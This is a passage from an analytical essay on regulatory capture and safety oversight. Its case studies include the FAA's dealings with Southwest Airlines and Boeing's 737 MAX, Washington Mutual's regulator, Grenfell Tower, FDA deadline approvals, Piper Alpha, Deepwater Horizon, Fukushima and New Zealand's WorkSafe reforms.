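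Watching several sites helps, but only a little when there are few. New Zealand had about five underground coal mines when the Pike River Royal Commission reported. If each of five mines had the same risks, all five would go ten years without a catastrophe about 61 per cent of the time under the bad regulator and 95 per cent under the good one. An accident would be much stronger evidence. At a single plant, at least one accident in ten years is nearly ten times as likely under the bad regulator, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the accident.

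In years without a serious accident, a facilitative regulator sees satisfied firms and meetings that go well. A strict regulator sees complaints and halted production, but not any disaster it prevented. Officials who learn from experience may therefore become more lenient even if industry has not captured them.

Even a small mine has ordinary injuries to count, such as crushed fingers, but their rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because the causes are different. A company can reduce injuries with better gloves and training in lifting while methane builds up in an unventilated void. The commission criticised the Department of Labour for basing its long-term strategy mainly on past injury rates and taking little account of early warning signs or the special features of high-hazard industries. The Robens committee had warned against relying wholly on such rates. A department that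 sends its inspectors where people get hurt most often may send too few to places where many people could die at once.

A regulator can instead track the failures that come before a disaster, such as disabled alarms and gas readings in the explosive range. These failures are more common than explosions, and more closely related to them than injuries like sprained backs are. Tracking them is useful only if firms record them honestly and someone reads the records and acts on them.

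### Norway's offshore regulator

Norway's oil industry is a hard case for critics of cooperation, because its regulator works closely with companies even though one accident can kill more than a hundred people. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123. Norway later built a system in which the law mostly sets the safety results companies must achieve and lets them choose the methods. The regulator, called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024 and now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, relies heavily on dialogue and trust, but it can also order changes, impose fines that grow until a company complies, and halt operations.

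It also has two safeguards that New Zealand's mining inspectorate lacked. Trade unions and employers meet regularly with the regulator, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The regulator publishes yearly figures on warning signs such as gas leaks and loss of control over wells, so it does not have to judge safety by injuries alone.

Even so, Norway's Office of the Auditor General criticised the regulator in 2019 after examining several cases in detail. It found that supervision had a limited effect on how the companies in those cases managed safety. The regulator had not checked well enough whether companies had corrected the faults it found, and it had not used its stronger powers when it should have.

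The regulator responded that it would follow up faults more closely. The broader defence of the Norwegian system, which the government had endorsed in a policy paper the year before, is that companies must remain responsible for safety because they know their installations best, and that trust encourages companies and workers to report problems. If inspectors approved every detail, managers might think safety was the inspectors' job.

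That is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods, but a weaker one for taking their word that they have fixed a fault, because a regulator can check a repair without telling the company how to make it. The auditors looked at a few troubled cases, so they did not show that cooperation fails across the whole industry, but they did show that detection and escalation can weaken even in a regulator with strong powers, union involvement and good data on warning signs. Years without a disaster would not have revealed this, but the auditors found it by checking what had happened to particular faults after the inspectors left.

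## Regulators that treated firms as customers

In 2008 American auditors examined a set of missed safety checks at one airline, using much the same method as Norway's auditors. One of the several causes they found was that the aviation regulator had come to see airlines as its customers.

### Southwest Airlines and the Customer Service Initiative

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and inspects American airlines. In a February 2003 speech quoted in AviationPros' *CSI*, its head announced a Customer Service Initiative. Firms had complained that different FAA offices gave them different answers. She promised written guidance for managers and told firms they could ask for a review of any inspector's decision, in Washington if necessary. In a fact sheet that April, the FAA (2003) assured firms they could do so "without fear of retribution" and reported a nine-point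 gain in a national index of customer satisfaction.

The agency defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates, services or information, which left out passengers. Firms can have fair grounds for appeal, such as an inspector's mistake or two different answers to the same question. But nobody appeals against leniency, because passengers never learn that an inspector has been lenient.

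The auditors reported their findings in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight and a flight attendant died. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to deal with a known danger, that required airlines to check older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed this check on 46 aircraft. The next day it told the FAA inspector who supervised its maintenance.

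The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft. The supervisor instead encouraged Southwest to use a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty. Southwest declared that it was now obeying the directive, but over eight days it flew the unchecked aircraft on 1,451 more flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When its mechanics inspected the aircraft, they found cracks in five.

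Under the disclosure programme, the FAA could forgive a violation only if the airline also corrected the cause. Southwest broke four directives eight times in about a year and a half, and the FAA kept accepting its disclosures. In Scholz's terms, the agency stayed flexible regardless of what the firm did.

*Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2008) records the testimony of Bobby Boutris, one of the two inspectors who exposed the affair. He said the supervisor had been suppressing his findings since 2003. When Boutris was assigned to examine how Southwest tracked directives, two of its managers asked the supervisor to take him off the job. The office manager backed Boutris, who told the airline that he would also look at the records of individual aircraft. Southwest reported the missed checks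 on the day he was due to start. Boutris concluded that the airline had searched its records because he was coming.

Someone later made an anonymous complaint against one of the two whistleblowers. The FAA took him off oversight for five months while it investigated, and never substantiated the complaint. The supervisor, who had admitted letting the aircraft fly, merely moved to another office. FAA managers also gave an inspector who oversaw Northwest Airlines a desk job after the airline complained about him. The auditors did not trace either decision to the Customer Service Initiative, but an agency that regards a firm as a customer is likely to take the firm's complaints about inspectors seriously.

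The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that FAA managers had fostered a culture that treated airlines, rather than passengers, as the primary customer. It thought this definition of the customer had had a "pervasively negative, although unintended, impact" on oversight. The problem came partly from the FAA's adoption of ISO 9001, a quality management standard that requires an organisation to satisfy its customers' requirements. An inspectorate that defines its customers as whoever applies to it ends up trying to satisfy the firms it inspects.

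The auditors also found causes that had little to do with treating airlines as customers. A single inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without his manager's signature. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA had been an FAA inspector under the same supervisor, and had joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the agency. The FAA office had not done 21 key inspections for at least five years. Nobody had reviewed Southwest's system for following directives since 1999, so that neglect began well before the initiative. The auditors had no document linking the supervisor's decision to the new definition, and wrote only that the case "appears to illustrate" its effect.

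In 2009 the inspector general told the Senate that the FAA had missed inspections at seven other major airlines, according to the Associated Press' *Investigator* (2009). One lenient supervisor therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Nobody was hurt at Southwest. AIN (2008) reported that Boeing considered the airline's plan to finish the checks within ten days technically valid, and that a safety expert said passengers had faced no risk. Boutris replied that the directive would not be necessary if manufacturers could predict accidents, and pointed out that Southwest was Boeing's largest customer. The FAA's own audit found that airlines carried out 98 per cent of the repairs and directives it ordered. This is reassuring about airlines in general, but it does not show how inspectors respond when they find the other 2 per cent.

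In September 2009 the FAA's new head, Randy Babbitt, said the agency would stop calling airlines customers and use the word "stakeholder" instead, according to AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009). The FAA renamed its Customer Service Initiative the Consistency and Standardization Initiative, but firms kept their right to appeal, as the aviation lawyer Prentice explains. The FAA also agreed to require a manager's signature on disclosures and a two-year wait before former inspectors could represent an airline they had inspected. It refused to rotate its principal inspectors because moving them all every three years would have cost $12 million a year, and it doubted that their families could keep relocating.

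These changes did not fix the problems in the office that oversaw Southwest. In a later audit, the inspector general found that the airline had carried 17.2 million passengers on aircraft that had not properly gone through safety checks, and again faulted the FAA, according to Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

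The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Under a programme that dates from 2005, a company such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who carry out certification tasks. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but the company pays and promotes them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), relying on a single sensor went against established engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

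In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off the software more than twenty times before the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an eighteen-month investigation. The report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. It found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had raised important problems inside the company without adequately informing the agency. According to Business Jet Traveler, one such employee raised concerns in 2016 that never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design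 changes.

The FAA had seen signs of divided loyalty before. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases, and the FAA made it promise that the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit would not advocate for the company. In a survey of FAA staff in early 2020, 54 per cent of those who certified aircraft thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 per cent thought it was under too much outside influence and that this affected safety. They answered after the crashes, which may have coloured their views.

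The FAA clearly failed over the MAX, but the evidence that it was captured is weaker. The committee's staff showed that Boeing withheld information and that the FAA's oversight suffered. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, since Boeing at least acted deliberately. But a deceived regulator may want to be strict and lack the facts it needs. Boeing was also under pressure to keep to its production schedule, and it had assumed that pilots would react to a fault faster than they did. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was basically sound and needed improvement rather than replacement.

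Congress also kept delegation but tightened it, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act gave the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's unit, prohibited managers from interfering with the unit's work and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later examined the Act in a hearing, *Three Years After Lion Air 610*.

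The FAA still delegates tasks to Boeing, but it has become more willing to use its powers. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped production at 38 aircraft a month. In the autumn of 2025 it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

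### The Office of Thrift Supervision and its largest bank

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated thrifts, American banks that lend mainly to home buyers. Congress created it in 1989 after hundreds of thrifts had failed. It relied on fees that thrifts paid twice a year, with larger thrifts paying more, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue.

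A thrift could also leave its regulator by changing its charter. American banks choose among several kinds of charter, and the choice determines which agency regulates them. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007. If Washington Mutual had left the OTS, the agency would have lost about an eighth of its income.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) called the banks it regulated "constituents", the word politicians use for the voters they represent. Its director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* (2010).

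Between 2004 and 2008, the agency's examiners recorded more than five hundred serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, many of them in how it made and sold risky mortgages. But their superiors relied on the bank's promises to improve and took no formal enforcement action until 2008. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, said that regulators had "understood the risk, but let the bank do it anyway", the Associated Press (2010) reported. New Zealand's inspectors had also accepted promises, but they knew much less about the state of the mine.

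The OTS was much firmer with another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and would have had to pay if Washington Mutual failed. In 2006 the FDIC asked to see the bank's loan files, and the OTS refused. "The OTS must really be afraid of what we might come across," an FDIC official commented. Investigators found that the OTS had put more effort into blocking the FDIC than into regulating the bank, according to American Banker.

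Washington Mutual's high-risk loans began to default in record numbers in 2006, and many borrowers lost their homes. By September 2008 depositors were withdrawing their money. The OTS closed the bank on 25 September, in the largest bank failure in American history, and JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion. Without a buyer, the failure might have used up the FDIC's entire $45 billion insurance fund.

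In *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed feeble oversight, weak regulatory standards and fighting between agencies. The Regulatory Review describes the conduct the subcommittee found as regulatory capture. The fees firms paid and their freedom to leave gave the OTS a clear motive for leniency, but they don't prove that it was lenient for that reason. Politics may have mattered as much. In 2003, with Reich present, his predecessor posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of regulations, beside bankers' representatives holding garden shears.

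Other regulators also did badly in those years. Wachovia, a larger bank under a different federal regulator, came close to failing a few days after Washington Mutual. Falling house prices and a widespread belief that banks could judge their own risks partly explain what happened at both banks. Congress abolished the OTS and gave most of its work to Wachovia's former regulator, which is also funded by fees from banks.

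### Building control and Grenfell Tower

In England, building control officers check that construction work meets safety rules. Councils once did nearly all of this work. Since the 1980s, private firms known as approved inspectors have competed with them, and for most projects the builder has chosen and paid whoever did the checking.

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, the inquiry found that people in the industry saw the building control inspector mainly as a source of help rather than an impartial enforcer, and that approved inspectors had a conflict of interest because they needed to win customers. The inquiry also found that the largest private inspector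 had failed to keep its building control "essentially regulatory", as quoted in Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*.

At Grenfell, however, the inspector worked for the council rather than a private firm. John Hoban, a surveyor, approved the cladding and insulation without reading their specifications in full, as Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’* reported from the hearings. He said that after staff cuts he had been handling as many as 130 projects at once. His evidence points more directly to a lack of resources than to competition, though competition may still have affected him indirectly, because a council with a reputation for being difficult loses work and fees to private rivals.

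Commercial pressure is easier to see at the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified the materials. The BBA tests building products and issues certificates, which manufacturers pay for and builders and inspectors rely on. The inquiry, as quoted by Inside Housing, found in the BBA "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers instead of insisting on high standards". The BBA issued misleading certificates for the type of cladding panel on the tower and for one of the insulation products.

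The manufacturers were also dishonest. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed for years how dangerous they were and caused the BBA to publish statements that Arconic knew to be false, according to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Even if Hoban had read every document he received, he would still have had a certificate that overstated the panels' safety. A certifier that depends on its customers' goodwill is easier to deceive because it is reluctant to ask for awkward test results. The inquiry also blamed decades of government failure and poor practice among builders, according to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

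Parliament had already removed part of the competition before the inquiry finished. Since October 2023, developers of tall residential buildings in England have had to apply to a new Building Safety Regulator instead of choosing who checks their buildings. Developers soon complained of long waits for approval, which is the usual objection to a monopoly.

The inquiry wanted the government to go further and consider removing commercial interest from building control, perhaps through a single national body. The government appointed the Building Control Independent Panel to examine this. The panel found fragmentation, conflicts of interest and inconsistent oversight across the system. It also found uneven capacity, which ending competition would not solve without more inspectors.

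### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the same features without the same record of failure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it fees when they apply for approval of a new medicine, and it uses much of the money to employ reviewers. In exchange, it accepts targets for how quickly it reviews applications. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for urgent ones. It renegotiates these targets with the industry every five years, much as a supplier would with a large customer.

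But the FDA can refuse approval, and a company it refuses cannot sell the drug in the United States or apply to a rival agency. The agency keeps the fee for a reviewed application whether or not it approves the drug, so it has no financial reason to favor approval, although it has reason to finish reviews on time.

Drug companies had a good argument for review targets. A slow regulator also does harm, because patients can die while they wait for a useful drug. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

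In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that, under the targets, approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 per cent of the deadline group would have been withdrawn. The estimate is imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

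The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were probably difficult to review too. This weakens the alternative explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. In a larger study in 2012, he and three others again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

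Researchers outside this dispute later found a similar pattern. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) notes that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 needed a significant safety action afterwards. Downing and colleagues studied these drugs in 2017 and found that safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to a deadline. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, perhaps because the quickest approvals are the easy ones. The risk therefore seems to come from having to decide while doubts remain, not from fast review itself.

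None of these studies tested whether fees make reviewers favour companies, because fees and deadlines were introduced together. Congress has also pushed for speed in other ways. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (2024) shows that over half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one special designation or faster route. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* (2026) predicts that the government's cut of about 3,500 FDA posts in April 2025 will slow both reviews and the detection of side effects.

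### Language, fees, competition and delegation

| Regulator | Did it treat firms as customers? | Did firms' fees fund it? | Could a firm choose another regulator? | Did firms do part of its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, airline maintenance to 2009 | Yes, in its own documents | No | No | Partly, by reporting their own violations |
| FAA, approval of the 737 MAX | Not in name after 2009 | No | No | Yes |
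| OTS | Yes, as "constituents" | Yes | Yes | No |
| English building control before 2023 | Often | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA, new drugs | Partly | Yes | No | Firms ran the trials, and the FDA reviewed the data |

Of the possible causes, the case for language is the weakest. After the FAA stopped using the word "customer", Boeing developed the MAX and Southwest again flew aircraft without proper checks. At the OTS, the word "constituent" may only have described a dependence that already existed. Words matter more when they lead to procedures, and changing the words does not remove those procedures. For example, a firm may gain a right of appeal that passengers lack, or a regulator may use customer satisfaction as a measure of success, as New Zealand's Department of Labour did.

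Funding a regulator through fees is dangerous mainly when firms can switch to another regulator. The OTS and the FDA both depended on fees from the firms they regulated, but only the OTS could lose a firm to another regulator by being strict. The FDA's fees gave companies influence over its timetable, and the evidence of harm from the fees concerns that timetable.

Regulators that compete for firms can feel pressure from one large firm or from many small ones. The OTS had reason to fear losing a single bank. A building inspector could easily withstand losing one builder, but builders talk to each other, and a reputation for strictness might drive many of them away. Competition need not make every regulator lenient, since a firm may value a respected certificate. But a builder who wants quick approval has little reason to pay for a stricter inspector.

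These comparisons rest on few cases, and three of the four agencies faced an inquiry because something had gone wrong. A regulator that called firms customers and did its job well would probably not have faced one. Only the drug studies compare large numbers of both good and bad decisions.

Delegation is different because it affects what a regulator knows. The FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest learned of the missed checks within a day and could have grounded the aircraft, so a stricter supervisor would have been enough to stop the flights. With the MAX, important facts about MCAS stayed inside Boeing, so a stricter FAA engineer would first have had to find out what the company's employees knew.

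## Regulators that also promoted the industry

Until 1996, American law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote air travel as well as make it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote air travel after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Seven years later, the FAA launched its Customer Service Initiative.

Governments have usually ended dual mandates like the FAA's by splitting the agency in two after an accident or a public dispute. The FAA's later dealings with Southwest suggest that ending a dual mandate is not enough to produce a strict regulator.

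### How promotion crowds out safety

Governments have a sensible reason to let one agency both promote and regulate an industry. Few people understand reactors or deep oil wells, and those who help build them also know how they fail. Officials who know what the oil is worth may also write fewer pointless rules.

A regulator that also promotes its industry can count the barrels produced, licences issued and royalties collected each year, but not the fires its inspectors prevented. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards the easily measured part of a job, the employee may shift effort away from the rest, and a larger reward can make the neglect worse. Suppose an office moves one engineer from inspecting platforms to processing drilling applications. It can then list perhaps a dozen more licences in its annual report. If the yearly chance of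 a disaster also rises from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, nobody will notice, because that adds only one disaster every five hundred years on average.

The two jobs also share a budget, so each new inspector leaves less money for promotion. They share a minister, who has probably promised voters more energy. An inspector who wants to stop a project must persuade a superior who is also responsible for the project's success, and then that person's superior. Anyone along the way can drop the matter without outsiders learning of the dispute. If the inspectors have their own agency, its head can take the disagreement to ministers or the public. Someone still has to choose between production and safety, but more people can see the choice.

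A dual mandate to regulate and promote an industry can weaken a regulator without any lobbying or capture. However, an industry that wants influence will find it easier to get from officials who already want the industry to grow.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, responsible both for encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and for licensing those stations. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering much larger reactors than those already running, and engineers disagreed about whether the emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke. The AEC's regulatory staff wanted more experiments, but the division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety research, and its director gave priority to a new reactor design.

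The dispute became public in 1972, when the AEC held hearings on its cooling rules and some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and development. The motives included distrust of the AEC and the government's wish, because of the oil crisis, for an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy.

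The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept much of the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, causing the operators to misjudge how much water was in the reactor. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent over a year trying to interest his superiors in the danger. He reached two of the commissioners only days before a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. But Creswell's superiors no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, and he could have met the same difficulty in any large organisation.

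### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas liquids leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental ran in the British part of the North Sea. The day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift apparently started the pump without knowing this. The leak exploded, the fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 men died.

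Britain's Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and offshore safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. But in the government's statement to Parliament on the disaster, the minister said the department had regularly inspected Occidental's platform, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the company over some of them (Hansard, 1990).

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, nevertheless called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety, and said they had missed clear faults that were easy to find (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He blamed persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance. He also questioned whether such inspections could ever show how well a company managed safety. For example, an inspector could check a sample of pumps and find them all in order, but learn nothing about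 what one shift tells the next.

Cullen's findings therefore point to a shortage of staff and a bad method as much as to conflicting goals. His remedies addressed all three. Operators would have to submit a safety case for the regulator to accept. This document identifies the main dangers on an installation and explains how the operator controls them. Responsibility for safety would move to the Health and Safety Executive, which Britain had set up after the Robens report. According to Barrell (1992), a separate division there would deal only with offshore safety and employ specialist inspectors. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations.

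Oil companies supported the move too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* quotes Conoco's British safety manager in favour of a single regulator under the Health and Safety Executive. If the companies had captured the Department of Energy, they would have had something to lose from the change, although few would have wanted to defend the old arrangement after 167 deaths.

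### Deepwater Horizon

The United States kept both jobs in one offshore agency for another two decades. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

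In January 2011, President Obama's national commission on the spill wrote that the agency had, "from birth", "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The agency also lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate rules. For example, no federal regulation required the pressure test that the crew misread hours before the blowout, or explained how to carry it out. The test should have warned them that the well was not sealed.

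The conflict of goals may have contributed to the lack of expertise, because a department that values an agency for its revenue has little reason to pay for engineers who would slow that revenue. But an agency responsible only for safety can also be short of engineers.

The Department of the Interior soon divided the agency into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, examined the new safety bureau in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). It found that American companies still did not have to show that they had major hazards under control before they began dangerous work, as companies in Britain did. The board also found that the bureau took too little part in audits of companies' safety systems and made too little use of data that might reveal a developing problem. The bureau had no forum like those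 in Britain and Norway, where workers, companies and the regulator could discuss safety.

The new American rules required companies to have a safety management programme. The CSB pointed out that BP, which operated the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had programmes before the blowout that would have met this requirement. The companies had failed to put them into practice. Dividing the agency had removed a conflict of interest, but the inspectors still could not demand the evidence they needed.

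### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's east coast and cut off power to its reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission found that both the agency and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, and that TEPCO had used its close relationship with its regulators to weaken the rules. This is a stronger case than most that people call capture because the evidence bears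 on intent, the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's standard to meet.

In his preface to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the government had entrusted the regulation of nuclear power to the bureaucracy that promoted it. But he attributed the accident's fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The commission's conclusions, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, instead trace the accident to "organizational and regulatory systems".

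The organisational explanation is better, because British and American regulators with dual mandates had also failed, in countries where attitudes to authority differ from Japan's. And the Onagawa plant, which another Japanese company had built on higher ground and closer to the earthquake, survived the same tsunami.

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the economy ministry. The new regulator wrote stricter rules and required every reactor to pass a review before restarting. In 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Separation from the ministry, the stricter rules and the memory of the accident all made it easier to refuse. Because all three came together, as they did in Britain after Piper Alpha, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

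### WorkSafe and the return to advice

New Zealand's Department of Labour did not have the full dual mandate, because another ministry promoted mining. After Pike River the government nevertheless created a regulator close to the single-purpose body Robens had wanted, WorkSafe New Zealand, which opened as a stand-alone agency in December 2013. The government also wrote new mining regulations and planned to cut workplace deaths and injuries by 25 per cent by 2020, according to the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's page *Responding to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy*. In 2015 Parliament replaced the 1992 Act with the Health and Safety at Work Act, with cross-party support.

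Ten years later, Peace, Crawford and colleagues argued in *Fifteen years after Pike River* (2025) that the number of deaths at work had not fallen substantially since 2010. They blamed weak enforcement and fines that had not kept up with inflation. They put New Zealand's rate of workplace deaths at twice Australia's, while Johnston reported in *Warning safety reforms risk another Pike River* that it was 60 per cent higher. Johnston also found that prosecutions had dropped from 87 in 2021 to 36 in 2023, and that New Zealand had fewer inspectors, workplace visits and legal notices for its size than Australia.

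The government elected in late 2023 thought WorkSafe was too punitive. Brooke van Velden, the Minister for Workplace Relations and Safety, set out her reasons in the Cabinet paper *Health and Safety Reform* (2025). She had visited 11 towns and cities and received comments from over a thousand people. Businesses told her they feared WorkSafe and could not get clear advice from it. One manufacturer complained that inspectors in Christchurch and Auckland had treated the same piece of equipment differently. Some inspectors did not know the industries they visited, and some guidance still dated from the 1992 Act. The minister concluded that a regulator "feared for its punitive actions" does not make workplaces safer. She wanted WorkSafe to help businesses take precautions in proportion to the risk and to root out "over-compliance".

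Some of these complaints deserve an answer. An inspector who doesn't know the industry can be both too harsh and too lenient, and Michael Firmin might have challenged Pike River's underground fan with a clear written standard to rely on. Firms that are afraid to ask questions may also hide problems. But the consultation recorded what people thought of the regulator, and it could not show whether firms would have fewer accidents under a gentler one. According to Johnston, officials who reviewed the ministry's analysis of the reform said safer workplaces looked like "a hopeful secondary effect".

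Without needing a new law, Van Velden told WorkSafe's board in 2025 to reconsider how it decided on prosecutions, and she divided its budget so that advice and enforcement had separate funds. Her Cabinet paper said this would make it easier to use funding to influence WorkSafe. RNZ's *Brooke van Velden shifts WorkSafe's focus from enforcement to advice* (2025) reported that she denied prosecutions would slow down and refused to provide new money. WorkSafe had already cut its permanent posts from 724 to 600, though it was recruiting again. Its new enforcement policy, adopted in early 2026, reserves prosecution for cases such as serious harm, repeated breaches and significant or negligent disregard for the law, according to Scoop's *Updated WorkSafe Enforcement Policies To Improve Safety Outcomes*.

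NZ Truck & Driver's *WorkSafe refocussed and launches road cone hotline* reported that the minister also wanted the public to have "a better experience" with WorkSafe and to comment on its inspections. This resembles the FAA's 2003 initiative, except that workers may comment too. WorkSafe's chief executive likewise wrote in SafetyNews of "the businesses and workers we exist to serve". Whether WorkSafe develops a client-service culture will depend on who answers the questions and what it does with the scores.

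Parliament passed the new law on 1 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 April 2027. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Businesses with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only critical risks, those likely to cause the most serious harm. Larger businesses must still manage all risks but give priority to critical ones.
- Industry groups, unions and others will be able to draft codes of practice for the minister to approve.
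- A business that follows an approved code for a risk will count as having complied with the Act, so WorkSafe will not be able to take enforcement action over that risk.

The first change may suit catastrophic hazards better than its critics allow. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* explains that a risk is legally critical if an accident would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, however unlikely the accident is. A methane explosion therefore counts even in a mine that has never had one. The Department of Labour had made the mistake of basing its strategy on past injuries. Engineering New Zealand's *Health safety changes leave concerns unresolved* nevertheless objects that duties should depend on the risk, not the size of the firm.

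The rule on codes is more worrying. New Zealand's mine inspectors had been hampered by the lack of an approved code for underground coal mining, so more codes could help. But if a mining company had followed an approved ventilation code that didn't cover where to put the main fan, an inspector who thought the fan dangerous might have had no power to act. Johnston reported that WorkSafe warned of this kind of gap before the law passed, and that the ministry acknowledged that relying on guidance instead of detailed regulations risked repeating the failure at Pike River. The ministry thought proper oversight could prevent this. Under the bill as introduced, WorkSafe reviews each draft code and may amend it before recommending it to the minister, so the safeguard depends on the quality of WorkSafe's own experts.

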